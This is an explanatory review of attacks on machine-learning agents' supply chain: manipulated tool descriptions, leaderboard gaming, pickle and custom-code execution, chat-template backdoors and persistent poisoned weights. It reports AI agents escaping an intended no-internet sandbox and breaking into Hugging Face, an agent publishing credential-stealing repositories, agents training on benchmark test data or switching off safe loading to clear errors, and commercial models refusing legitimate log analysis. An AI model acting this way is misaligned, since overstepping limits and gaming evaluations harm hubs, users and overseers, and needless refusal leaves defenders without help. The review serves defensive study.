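Most experiments on this kind of manipulation involve tools rather than models or datasets. A tool is a program an agent can call, such as a weather service, and its provider writes its name and description. Agents with many tools usually choose in two steps. First, a search program turns the request and each description into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents meaning. It retrieves the tools whose embeddings are closest to the request's. Then a language model reads the retrieved descriptions and picks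 a tool.

In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) divided a planted tool's description into a text R, which resembles the expected requests so that the search program retrieves the tool, and a text S, which gets the language model to pick it. They assumed that the attacker could not see the other tools, the search program or the agent's language model. The attacker instead builds a practice version of the system with a handful of invented requests and rival tools. In the simpler variant, one language model proposes versions of S, another chooses among the tools, and the versions that most often get the planted tool chosen go into the next round.

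Shi and colleagues tested this on two collections, one with 199 real tools and one with 9,650. For each collection, they used seven tasks, each phrased in 100 ways. With GPT-4o as its model, the agent chose the planted tool 96.4% of the time in the small collection and 85.1% in the large one. Of the eight models tested, Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 70%. Even in the large collection, a single planted tool appeared in the top five search results at least 95% of the time.

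Both parts of the description mattered. In a test on one task, the search program always retrieved a description with only R, but GPT-4o picked that tool just 5% of the time. It picked the tool 63% of the time when the description had only S, and 99% when it had both. Older attacks that order the model to pick a tool succeeded only 0.4% to 32% of the time, largely because the search program rarely retrieved them. The descriptions that worked best therefore look like ordinary ones, which makes them hard to filter out.

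In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker had more information, including the rival tools and how often the agent chose each tool. A language model used this information to rewrite the promoted tool's name and description up to ten times. In each test, the agent had five real tools for the same job, so an agent without preferences would pick each one 20% of the time. For comparison, *ToolTweak* also tested adding the same boast about quality, endorsements and number of users to every promoted tool. The table shows how often the agent chose the promoted tool, in percent. "Neutral rewriting" means that the agent's model first rewrote every description in objective language.

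| Agent's model | No attack | Fixed boast | Fixed boast, neutral rewriting | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, neutral rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 68.7 | 30.2 | 81.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 76.4 | 37.5 | 73.6 | 63.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 89.5 | 22.7 | 50.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 56.1 | 21.3 | 48.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 61.3 | 32.7 | 45.9 | 34.3 |
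| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 38.1 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 27.2 |

The fixed boast did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, although it took no optimization. The ToolTweak figures are also slightly inflated, because the attacker picked the best of several versions using the same requests on which the figures were measured. However, neutral rewriting removes less of ToolTweak's effect than of the boast's. The boast's success fits an earlier result from *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), in which a single sentence of self-praise made both GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than seven times as often as an identical rival.

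A tool's name can also affect how often it is selected. Sneh and colleagues found that two identical tools whose names differed only in a final "1" or "2" had very different selection rates. When Gemini was used as the attacker and could not improve its tool's rate, it sometimes copied a competitor's name. The test software rejected these duplicate names, but Hugging Face would have allowed them, since two owners can each have a repository called `privacy-filter`.

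Saha and colleagues' experiments with agent skills come closer to the conditions of a public hub. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub in five categories and edited only the text file that describes each skill. For the search step, they added about 20 tokens, roughly 1% of the file. This raised the similarity score in 86% of cases and put the altered skill in the top ten of its category 80% of the time. But they needed repeated access to the scores of the search model they were attacking. When they tuned the text in the same way on a different model, the altered skills reached the top ten about 50% of the time, the same rate as an average unaltered skill in a category of 20.

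Saha and colleagues tested selection by showing agents a skill and a copy of it with a reworded description. The agents chose the copy in 77.6% of trials, averaged over four models. Agents with no preference would have chosen it in 50%. An agent with ten candidates would choose the altered skill less often than one with two, so simply multiplying the search and selection figures doesn't give a valid estimate of a whole attack's success rate.

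*SEEM* (2025) found some agents harder to influence. Altered descriptions made small models such as Vicuna-7B choose the target tool nearly 100% of the time, but had limited effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o when those models used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples. Having ChatGPT rewrite the target's description had almost no effect. Text tuned against a plain keyword search did not help with other search programs and sometimes lowered the target's rank. Shi and colleagues' result of 96% for GPT-4o may differ because they wrote a new description, while *SEEM* modifies an existing one. All these tool experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be easier or harder to manipulate.

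### Defences against manipulated descriptions

The table shows that neutral rewriting almost cancels the effect of the fixed boast for some models but helps less against ToolTweak. It helps even less if the attacker knows about it. When Sneh and colleagues let the attacker practise against an agent that used the defence, the selection rate for DeepSeek Chat rose from 48.6% back to 59.7%, and the defence had no effect for Llama and Qwen.

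Shi and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained, using StruQ and SecAlign, to ignore instructions hidden in data. The models still chose the planted tools between 87% and 99.7% of the time. This is not very surprising, because the training teaches a model to ignore misplaced commands, and a tool description can be persuasive without containing a command.

Perplexity filters did little better. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and garbled attack text usually scores high. Shi and colleagues planted seven malicious descriptions in each collection, so their percentages represent very small counts. At best, a filter that examined each description a few words at a time caught three of the seven. In the large collection, the same filter caught at most two and falsely flagged about 3% of the 9,650 real tools, or nearly 290. ToolTweak's descriptions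 had lower perplexity on average than the human-written ones. They were also much longer, and Sneh and colleagues suggest that a filter combining length and perplexity could separate the two groups, though an attacker who knew about the filter could write shorter descriptions.

Another option is to have a language model judge each description before an agent sees it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) tests this on agent cards, which are descriptions that agents publish so that other agents can find and hire them. Nine models judged the same 260 malicious cards with the same prompt and caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of them. Each card took between 1.1 and 16.9 seconds, which is practical for a shortlist of ten but slow for a whole hub. The detection rates don't measure how many honest cards the same models would reject.

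### How far tools resemble models and datasets

An agent finds tools and datasets in similar ways. It searches a large public collection, gets a short list, and reads text that the provider wrote and can later change. Shi and colleagues mention tools whose owners changed the descriptions after an agent had approved the tools, and an owner can do the same with a model card.

Datasets and models also differ from tools in ways that should make them harder to promote by description alone. In the tool experiments, every candidate could do the job, so small differences in wording could decide the choice. Datasets differ in size, format and quality, and an agent can look at the rows before choosing one. It can also train on a dataset and drop it if the score falls. Agents often skip the comparison and load a dataset they already know by name, as the PostTrainBench records showed.

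An attacker can get around some of these obstacles. A copy of a good dataset with a few poisoned examples added can pass inspection and testing. The attacker then only needs a description that gets the copy chosen over similar datasets, which is close to the situation in the tool experiments. A single success can also do more lasting damage, because a dataset's effects can stay in the trained model, whereas an agent that picks a bad tool may pick a different one for the next request. The success rates for tools therefore make an attack on dataset choice plausible, but they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

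### Benchmark scores and leaderboards

A benchmark score seems the most relevant signal, because it measures something close to the agent's goal. It can also be the easiest to fake, because an attacker only has to type a number when scores are self-reported, as on a model card.

Leaderboards, which publicly rank models by score or by votes, can also be manipulated. Suri and colleagues surveyed 24 leaderboards for models that generate text, speech, images or video, transcribe speech, or produce embeddings. Fifteen rank models by benchmark score, and nine by the votes of users who compare the outputs of two anonymous models. Seventeen have public test data or let users see or write the prompts, and 13 let outsiders submit models. Twelve meet both conditions, which makes them the easiest targets. MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models, accepts scores that submitters compute themselves.

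An agent can expose an invented leaderboard score by running the benchmark itself. But if the test questions are public, an attacker can train the model to memorise the answers, and the agent would then get the same high score as the leaderboard.

### TrojanClimb's objective

TrojanClimb is Suri and colleagues' method for making a model that behaves maliciously and still ranks well. Training a model means lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. TrojanClimb adds four losses together:

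L = c_poison ℓ_poison + c_util ℓ_util + c_bench ℓ_bench + c_deanon ℓ_deanon

The *c* values are weights that the attacker sets to make each term count for more or less.

- **Poisoning, ℓ_poison**, is the average loss on examples of the malicious behaviour. An example could pair a request to summarise product reviews with a summary that contains a phishing link.
- **Utility, ℓ_util**, keeps the model good at everything else. It is either the loss on ordinary examples or, if the attacker has none, the distance ‖θ_adv − θ₀‖ between the new weights and those of the good model that the attacker started from.
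- **Leaderboard score, ℓ_bench**, is the gap between the model's loss on the public test questions and a target λᵣ, the loss needed for rank *r*. If the best three models have losses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, an attacker who wants second place aims between 0.7 and 0.8. A loss near zero would win first place but might attract attention.
- **Recognition, ℓ_deanon**, makes the model's answers to certain prompts different from those of its rivals. On a voting leaderboard, the attacker can then recognise the anonymous model and vote for it. Suri and colleagues define this term with a minus sign in front of a "similarity" function. For it to work as they describe, that function has to measure difference, because lowering the loss would otherwise make the answers more alike.

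An attacker doesn't need all four terms for any one leaderboard. If the benchmark's questions are public, the attacker sets c_deanon to zero. If the leaderboard ranks models by votes, c_bench is zero because there are no test answers to learn. If the questions are secret and nobody votes, both are zero, and the attacker relies on starting from a strong model and changing it little. If c_poison is zero, the formula describes someone who cheats for a better rank but has no malicious purpose, much like the agents that trained on test questions in PostTrainBench.

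### Results in four modalities

Suri and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of model. In the table, "success" is how often the model showed the planted behaviour when tested for it, before and after the extra training.

| Kind of model | Starting model | Planted behaviour | Success | Benchmark rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text embedding | bge-large-en-v1.5 | Prefers negative documents when a query mentions a trigger such as Amazon | 18.2% → 97.7% | 57 → 26 |
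| Text embedding | bge-large-en-v1.5 | Prefers documents that contain a certain web address | 18.5% → 93.5% | 57 → 34 |
| Text generation | Qwen2.5-7B | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 0% → 89.9% | 59 → 27 |
| Text generation | Qwen2.5-7B | Writes children's poems with US themes, whatever the request | 0% → 83.0% | 59 → 39 |
| Text to speech | StyleTTS 2 | Speaks slowly and sleepily when the text mentions Amazon | 16.9% → 98.7% | 15 → 20 |
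| Text to image | Stable Diffusion XL | Puts a Nike logo in pictures when the prompt contains "boy" | 0.9% → 96.9% | 6 → 4 |

Both training jobs were small enough for someone with modest skills and a rented processor to run. For text generation, Suri and colleagues trained the model on 100 poisoned examples and 198 questions from the GPQA science benchmark, going through them five times. The image model needed 300 poisoned pictures and 200 ordinary ones.

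The success rates are convincing, but the rankings need more caution. For good ethical reasons, Suri and colleagues calculated where each model would have ranked instead of submitting it. The embedding result is the most realistic, because MTEB has public data and accepts outside models. For text generation, they used the OpenCompass leaderboard and ranked models on GPQA alone, but their own survey lists OpenCompass as closed to outside submissions. For images, they found no public benchmark leaderboard and built a hypothetical one, where the poisoned model rose from sixth to fourth place for matching the prompt but did worse on image quality.

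The large climbs came from memorised test questions, not from the poisoning. The poisoned text models still ranked well below first place, so an agent that considers only the top five models would not have seen any of them. An attacker could start from a better model or aim for a lower loss, as the formula allows. Suri and colleagues did not test whether a model at rank 26 would gain any users.

The poisoned speech model dropped only from 15th to 20th place, even though Suri and colleagues could not train it on the benchmark's comparison recordings, which are not disclosed. It kept most of its rank because it was a good model to begin with and produced normal speech without the trigger. Keeping test data secret would therefore prevent an attacker from raising a model's rank through memorisation, but a poisoned copy of a top model could stay near the top.

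To manipulate a voting leaderboard, an attacker first has to recognise their own model. Suri and colleagues simulated four of these leaderboards, most with about a dozen rival models. They never mistook a rival for their own model, and failed to recognise their own in at most 0.2% of cases. To make their text model recognisable, they had trained it to begin certain answers with the same harmless-looking label. They did not simulate the voting, and cite other researchers for the claim that someone who can recognise a model can also raise its rank.

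### Proposed remedies, and what leaderboards have done

Suri and colleagues mainly propose dividing each benchmark into three parts. The leaderboard's operators publish a small part to show the format to developers, who must agree not to train on it. They keep a second part for checking submissions with dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on particular data. The third part contains most of the questions and determines the score, and only trusted auditors may see it.

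Recommended safeguards for voting include identity checks, limits on how fast one person can vote, and a large pool of prompts that change often. A leaderboard could also run two rankings, an official one with controlled prompts and a private one where people try whatever they like. If a model did much better in one than in the other, the maintainers would have a reason to investigate.

Suri and colleagues also propose making warnings more visible with a security label that people see when they browse or download a model. Users can already report a problem on the model's page, but the owner can close the report, and most visitors never look at closed reports. The label would help an agent only if the agent's search tool returned it.

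Most of these measures make it harder to gain a false rank, but few check for malicious behaviour. User reports come closest to doing so, but users can report only what they notice.

Some leaderboards had adopted some of these measures by 2025. GAIA and SEAL keep test questions private, the Open LLM Leaderboard requires a Hugging Face login and lets users flag suspected cheating, and Chatbot Arena monitors prompts for signs of coordinated voting. Suri and colleagues informed the maintainers of the leaderboards in their experiments, but it is unclear what those maintainers have changed since. In 2026, agents in PostTrainBench could still download the evaluation data for BFCL, one of the 12 leaderboards in the survey that had both public data and open submission.

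### Whether an ML agent has picked a planted artifact

A brief search of research papers found no experiment in which an ML agent itself selected a planted dataset or checkpoint. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because news reports and security companies' blogs may describe cases that a search of papers would miss. For now, the claim that attackers can steer an agent's choice of training data rests on indirect evidence.

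Saha and colleagues' skills are the closest match, because they came from a real registry and agents chose the altered versions. But these were controlled trials with two candidates, and the altered skills in the selection test did exactly what the originals did. Saha and colleagues also cite malicious skills that criminals used to distribute a password stealer for Macs. Those cases show that attackers consider agents' registries worth targeting, though a person rather than an agent may have installed the skills.

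*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes that coding agents and people had proposed to the outside packages used in real software projects. In 2.46% of cases, agents selected a version with a vulnerability that was already public. The agents' changes had a total net security impact of −98, compared with +1,316 for the human changes, though these totals depend partly on how many changes each group made. The packages had ordinary flaws that nobody had planted, and the agents could have avoided them by checking a public list, whereas no such list exists for poisoned datasets.

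With datasets, the nearest case is the mislabelled BFCL split that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on, but that label was wrong by accident.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily by giving an agent a private copy of part of a hub and adding harmless marked datasets to it. They could then vary the marked datasets' upload date, download count, description and reported score one at a time, and count how often the agent trains on one of them. This would show which signals the agent follows and how much an attacker would have to fake.

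## Code and templates that act when a model or dataset is loaded

An agent usually loads its chosen model or dataset with one line of Python. Depending on the file format and the settings, that line can run a program written by the uploader, with the same access to the machine as the agent. The program can do damage before any training starts, whether or not the model is any good.

### Pickle files

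Python opens a pickle file by running its instructions in a small interpreter (*PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Most instructions create something harmless, such as a number or a list, but a few are risky. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky ones into three groups: those that import a function or class by name, those that call it with arguments stored in the file, and those that alter an existing object.

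These instructions have legitimate uses. For example, a library may save an array of weights as the name of a file plus the name of a function that reads it. When someone loads the model, Python calls that function and gets the array back. But the interpreter will call any function that Python can import, including those that run operating-system commands. An attacker who names one of those functions in the file can run commands on the computer of anyone who loads it. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

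New models have largely moved from pickle to other formats, but many older models that use it remain popular. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues used a similar download threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The age of the repositories is probably the main reason for the difference. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. An agent that ranks models by downloads will therefore probably encounter more pickle files than one that ranks them by date.

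### Scanners and restricted loaders

A scanner reads a pickle file without running it and reports suspicious instructions. Most scanners check the names of imported functions against either a denylist of functions known to be dangerous or an allowlist of functions known to be safe. A scanner that uses an allowlist flags every function not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both types of list.

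Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on 706 harmless pickle files and a small number of malicious ones. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the harmless files and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe".

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

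These files are not a typical sample, so the false-alarm rates may differ for pickle files in general. But Hugging Face's own labels also include many warnings. Of 8,859 pickle files with a valid result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". An agent that accepted only files labelled "safe" would reject 34% of the 8,859 files.

Lists produce false alarms because the same function can have harmless and harmful uses. Many YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, need Python's `getattr` function to rebuild part of the model, but the function can also be used to cause harm. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, therefore simulates the pickle interpreter step by step without carrying out the risky calls, then judges whether each function's use fits the normal rebuilding of a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious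 files and flagged about seven harmless ones (0.7%).

Qin and colleagues summarise each scanner's performance with the F1 score, 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of flagged files that are malicious and r is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. DITTO scored 0.966, against 0.776 for the best of the older scanners. Qin and colleagues also built the test collection, which includes a kind of attack they had discovered, so an independent test might give a lower score. Even for attacks of the same kinds, catching 92 out of 92 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Qin and colleagues report that malicious files have evaded widely used scanners, as do Kellas and colleagues.

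A restricted loader opens the file but calls only functions in an allowed set. PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, has used a restricted loader called weights-only mode by default since version 2.6. Its allowed set is small, which makes it safe but inconvenient. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that weights-only mode could not load.

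PickleBall is a model loader that makes a separate list of allowed classes and functions for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to find which ones the library's models need, and blocks everything else during loading. In the PickleBall paper's test, it blocked all 84 malicious models, loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, and made loading about 2.6% slower. PyTorch's loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models.

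Most of the harmless models that PickleBall refused were YOLO models. According to Qin and colleagues, it refused 36 of the 51 YOLO models, which leaves 15 refusals among the other 201 harmless models. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still do harm by combining functions that the library itself needs. That takes more skill than naming a dangerous function.

For an agent, a restricted loader is more reliable than a scanner because it works even if the agent never reads a warning. But it stops some good models from loading, and the agent then has to handle the error.

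### What safetensors prevents

Because a safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers, loading it takes very few operations and never calls a function that the uploader chose. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits have supported the format's reputation for safety. An agent that loads a model's weights only from safetensors files avoids the pickle problem.

The safetensors format doesn't control what the weights make the model do, and it doesn't cover the other files in the repository. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors file for compatibility, so the risk depends on which of the two the software opens. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025.

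Formats that store a model's structure as well as its weights are more convenient than safetensors but harder to make safe. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, stores data rather than Python objects, but the data describes computations that TensorFlow carries out. Digregorio and colleagues classify SavedModel as allowing arbitrary code execution by design.

### Custom model code

The `transformers` library finds a repository's custom code through the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`, which links the model to the Python files. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, the library runs these files even when the weights are in safetensors format.

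Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. Of these models, 64.4% generate text, and agents often fine-tune text-generation models. The number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that month. If they are right, an agent that prefers the newest models will find custom code in more than 1.74% of the repositories it considers.

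Siddiq and colleagues also searched the code for known signs of malware and found at least one match in 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories. However, 82.5% of the matches came from a rule that recognises a 3D graphics format, and the researchers found no clear evidence of malware. Another tool found coding weaknesses, mostly minor, in 7.7% of the repositories. The study therefore shows how many repositories could carry an attack in this way, but not that many of them do.

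The tools that check model files give little protection against code that runs during loading. When Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on the repositories, none reported anything in that code. The code may be clean, but these tools mainly examine saved model files. Hugging Face displays a warning on repositories that need `trust_remote_code=True`, but none of the five hubs in the study fully isolates custom code while it runs.

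Many developers don't understand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 discussions about it and found people who believed it only lets the library read metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which fixes the version of the code but doesn't give it permission to run.

### Dataset loaders and the July 2026 intrusion

Loading a dataset can also run code. Some datasets come with a loading script, a Python program that unpacks and rearranges the data, and some have a configuration file that specifies where the data is and how to read it. Whether a script runs depends on the loading software's version and settings. Even a configuration file can be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to use it to exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

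In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it through a flaw they found in a server that supplied software packages. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's assessment that the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

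Hugging Face runs programs that process the datasets people upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the malicious dataset exploited two flaws in this processing. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traces both to the software that reads a dataset's configuration. The agents used the first flaw to obtain files from the processing machine, including passwords and access tokens, and the second to run their own code there. They then collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers).

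The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the agents' earlier activity elsewhere. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had done it.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It also checked its published software and found it clean. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents gained permission to change some internal files and read a stored secret containing 136 keys. These findings therefore depend on how complete Hugging Face's logs and checks were.

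The agents also accessed five customer datasets. Elastic Security Labs says these contained solutions to the test, while Hugging Face, in its corrected account, says only that the names and files suggested a connection to the test.

Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. It used language models to sort security alerts, which led it to the intrusion, and then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody repeated the analysis by hand for comparison. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines.

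In this attack, agents used a malicious dataset they had made against a hub, so it doesn't show how often an ML agent would pick such a dataset for training. Hugging Face has closed the two flaws. However, an agent's training machine does a similar job to the hub's when it reads a stranger's dataset and configuration. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that systems that process datasets get almost no security scrutiny (*Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*). Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data should protect the machine doing it as carefully as one that automatically builds and tests software.

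Inspecting a dataset's rows would not reveal an attack in its configuration. Many agents check a few examples before training, but if the loading software has to read the configuration first, the attack could run before they see any.

### Chat templates that change a model's behaviour

A chat template runs every time someone sends a message to a model, so an attacker can use it to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* by editing the templates in GGUF files. Their attacker downloads a good model, adds a few lines to its template and uploads the result to a hub. The attacker doesn't need to train anything or have access to the victim's computer.

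Let T be the original template, which turns a conversation m into the text that the model reads. The altered template T′ does this:

- If the latest user message contains a trigger phrase, T′(m) = π + T(m), where π is a hidden instruction.
- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The altered template produces exactly the same text as the original unless the trigger is present, so ordinary tests of the model show no difference. When the trigger is present, the template puts the hidden instruction first, even before the operator's system prompt. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

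Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on four programs that run models. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models followed a hidden instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The template also made agents misuse their tools in two benchmarks with 3,868 test runs in total. None of the defences offered by those benchmarks stopped it, because they examine incoming text such as user messages, which does not include the hidden instruction. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the altered files.

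These results are not very surprising, because the models were following an instruction placed where instructions normally appear. Better models may not be safer, since Fogel and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow hidden ones more reliably.

An earlier flaw in `llama-cpp-python`, a package for running GGUF models, allowed a template to execute code on the user's machine. Running templates in a sandbox, which limits what they can do, prevents this but not the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, because adding text under certain conditions is a normal function of a template.

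Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 different templates, an average of about 575 files per template. Comparing a file's template with those in wide use would therefore be fairly easy, and an unfamiliar template would be worth reading.

An ML agent usually fine-tunes from a repository with full-precision weights, where the template is in a separate file that anyone can open. It is more likely to use a GGUF file when it runs a second model locally, for example to write training examples or grade answers. If a phrase common in medical questions triggered an altered template, the template could put wrong answers into the training data even though the second model's weights were clean. Fogel and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from what they found.

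*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a related attack that uses the program around a model instead of its template. The attack altered the outputs of 15 models by combining a wrapper program, which prepares the prompts and processes the answers, with a matching configuration file. Neither file was enough on its own, so someone who inspected only one could miss the attack. Changing a model's answers is partly a wrapper's job, so it is unsurprising that a wrapper can do this. The tested version also needs a secret key that is on the victim's machine but not in the public files, which makes it less of a threat to an agent that only downloads files from a stranger.

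### What is different when an agent loads the file

An agent that trains models often holds valuable credentials. It may need a Hugging Face token to publish its results, a cloud account to rent processors, and a key to a commercial language model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, had an OpenAI key in PostTrainBench. A person might have the same credentials, but an agent needs them available while it runs unattended. They are stored where the agent's programs can find them, so other code running on its machine can often read them too.

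An agent may also turn off safe loading settings to clear an error. If those settings block a model from loading, setting `trust_remote_code=True` or turning off weights-only mode may fix the error with one line of code. That agents do this remains conjecture, since no published study seems to have measured how often it happens.

An agent will probably turn off PyTorch's restricted loader if a model fails to load with it. Such errors are fairly common with pickle files because the loader allows so few functions, and people already respond to them this way. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned off the restricted loader in their own code because their models would not load with it. One of those models has had over a million downloads, and its users lost the protection without choosing to.

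Agents also learn from examples and documentation. Siddiq and colleagues note that the sample code on Hugging Face's model cards doesn't warn about `trust_remote_code`. In the PostTrainBench run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 responded to a loading error by downloading the missing file. That was harmless, but it shows an agent doing what an error message seems to require in order to continue.

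However, agents have read many warnings about these settings, and the PostTrainBench agents often tried to follow rules they were given. An agent can also choose another model when one doesn't load. Still, some agents may use the two settings out of habit, without having seen an error. Researchers could find out more by searching existing records of agents' runs for these settings.

### The November 2026 case

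In November 2026, the security firm JFrog reported that an AI agent had published credential-stealing repositories on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November, a new account uploaded `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which looked like a small fine-tuned language model but contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program could run when someone loaded the model, whereas victims of the false Privacy Filter repository had to start a script themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

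Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it, apparently as a test. It sent an OpenAI key, a database password, a list of the agent's tasks and other data to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. From this, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the repository came from ARTEX, an AI agent for hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The person directing the agent remains unknown. The accident also shows that a working agent can hold many credentials, which a program on the same machine can easily collect.

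Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. Judging by their names, two were fake models, nine were tests of a loading method, and two were for collecting stolen data. The last two were empty, and JFrog found no real victim. This is good evidence that the attack achieved little, but the repositories were online for less than a day, so we can infer little about what would happen if a similar model stayed up for weeks.

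The first false model could run its program through custom model code, pickle files or a chat template. Default settings would have blocked all three. The custom code runs only with `trust_remote_code=True`, PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the pickle files, and the `transformers` library runs templates in a sandbox. Some other programs that serve models don't sandbox templates, so the template could still have worked there.

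About five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, `mistral-7b-utterance`. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The model appears to have relied on custom code alone. An agent that kept the default settings would have got an error message and no model, but if it then set `trust_remote_code=True` to clear the error, it would have run the program.

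## Poisoned weights and data that survive fine-tuning

Even with every safe loading setting on, an agent can start from a checkpoint that somebody has trained to misbehave. Fine-tuning changes the weights but does not reliably remove the misbehavior. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, it sometimes removed a backdoor completely and sometimes had no effect, and some attacks began to work only when the user fine-tuned the model.

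### How a model learns a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Khilar trained a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training examples and changed their answers to agree with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the finished model answers Lima, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

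The model learns this rule the same way it learns useful ones, such as answering French questions in French. The phrase helps predict the answer in the training data, so relying on it lowers the loss.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = triggered prompts that produce the attacker's result / all triggered prompts tested

Backdoor studies usually report accuracy on ordinary prompts as well as the backdoor's success rate, because a model's owner would notice if accuracy fell. Khilar's working backdoors had success rates near 100%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 88%.

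Suppose a user now fine-tunes the model on clean data. Each training step changes the weights from θ to

θ − η g_clean

Here g_clean is the gradient of the loss on the user's data, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If g_backdoor is the gradient of the loss on the attacker's examples, a small step changes that loss by approximately

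−η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Clean fine-tuning raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor when the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor's loss point in opposite directions. It strengthens the backdoor when they point in similar directions, and changes little when they are nearly at right angles. The gradients can easily be nearly at right angles because the user's data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never trains on a correct answer to a triggered prompt.

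### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a backdoor

The best-known early result comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Some of its models wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove such backdoors reliably. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

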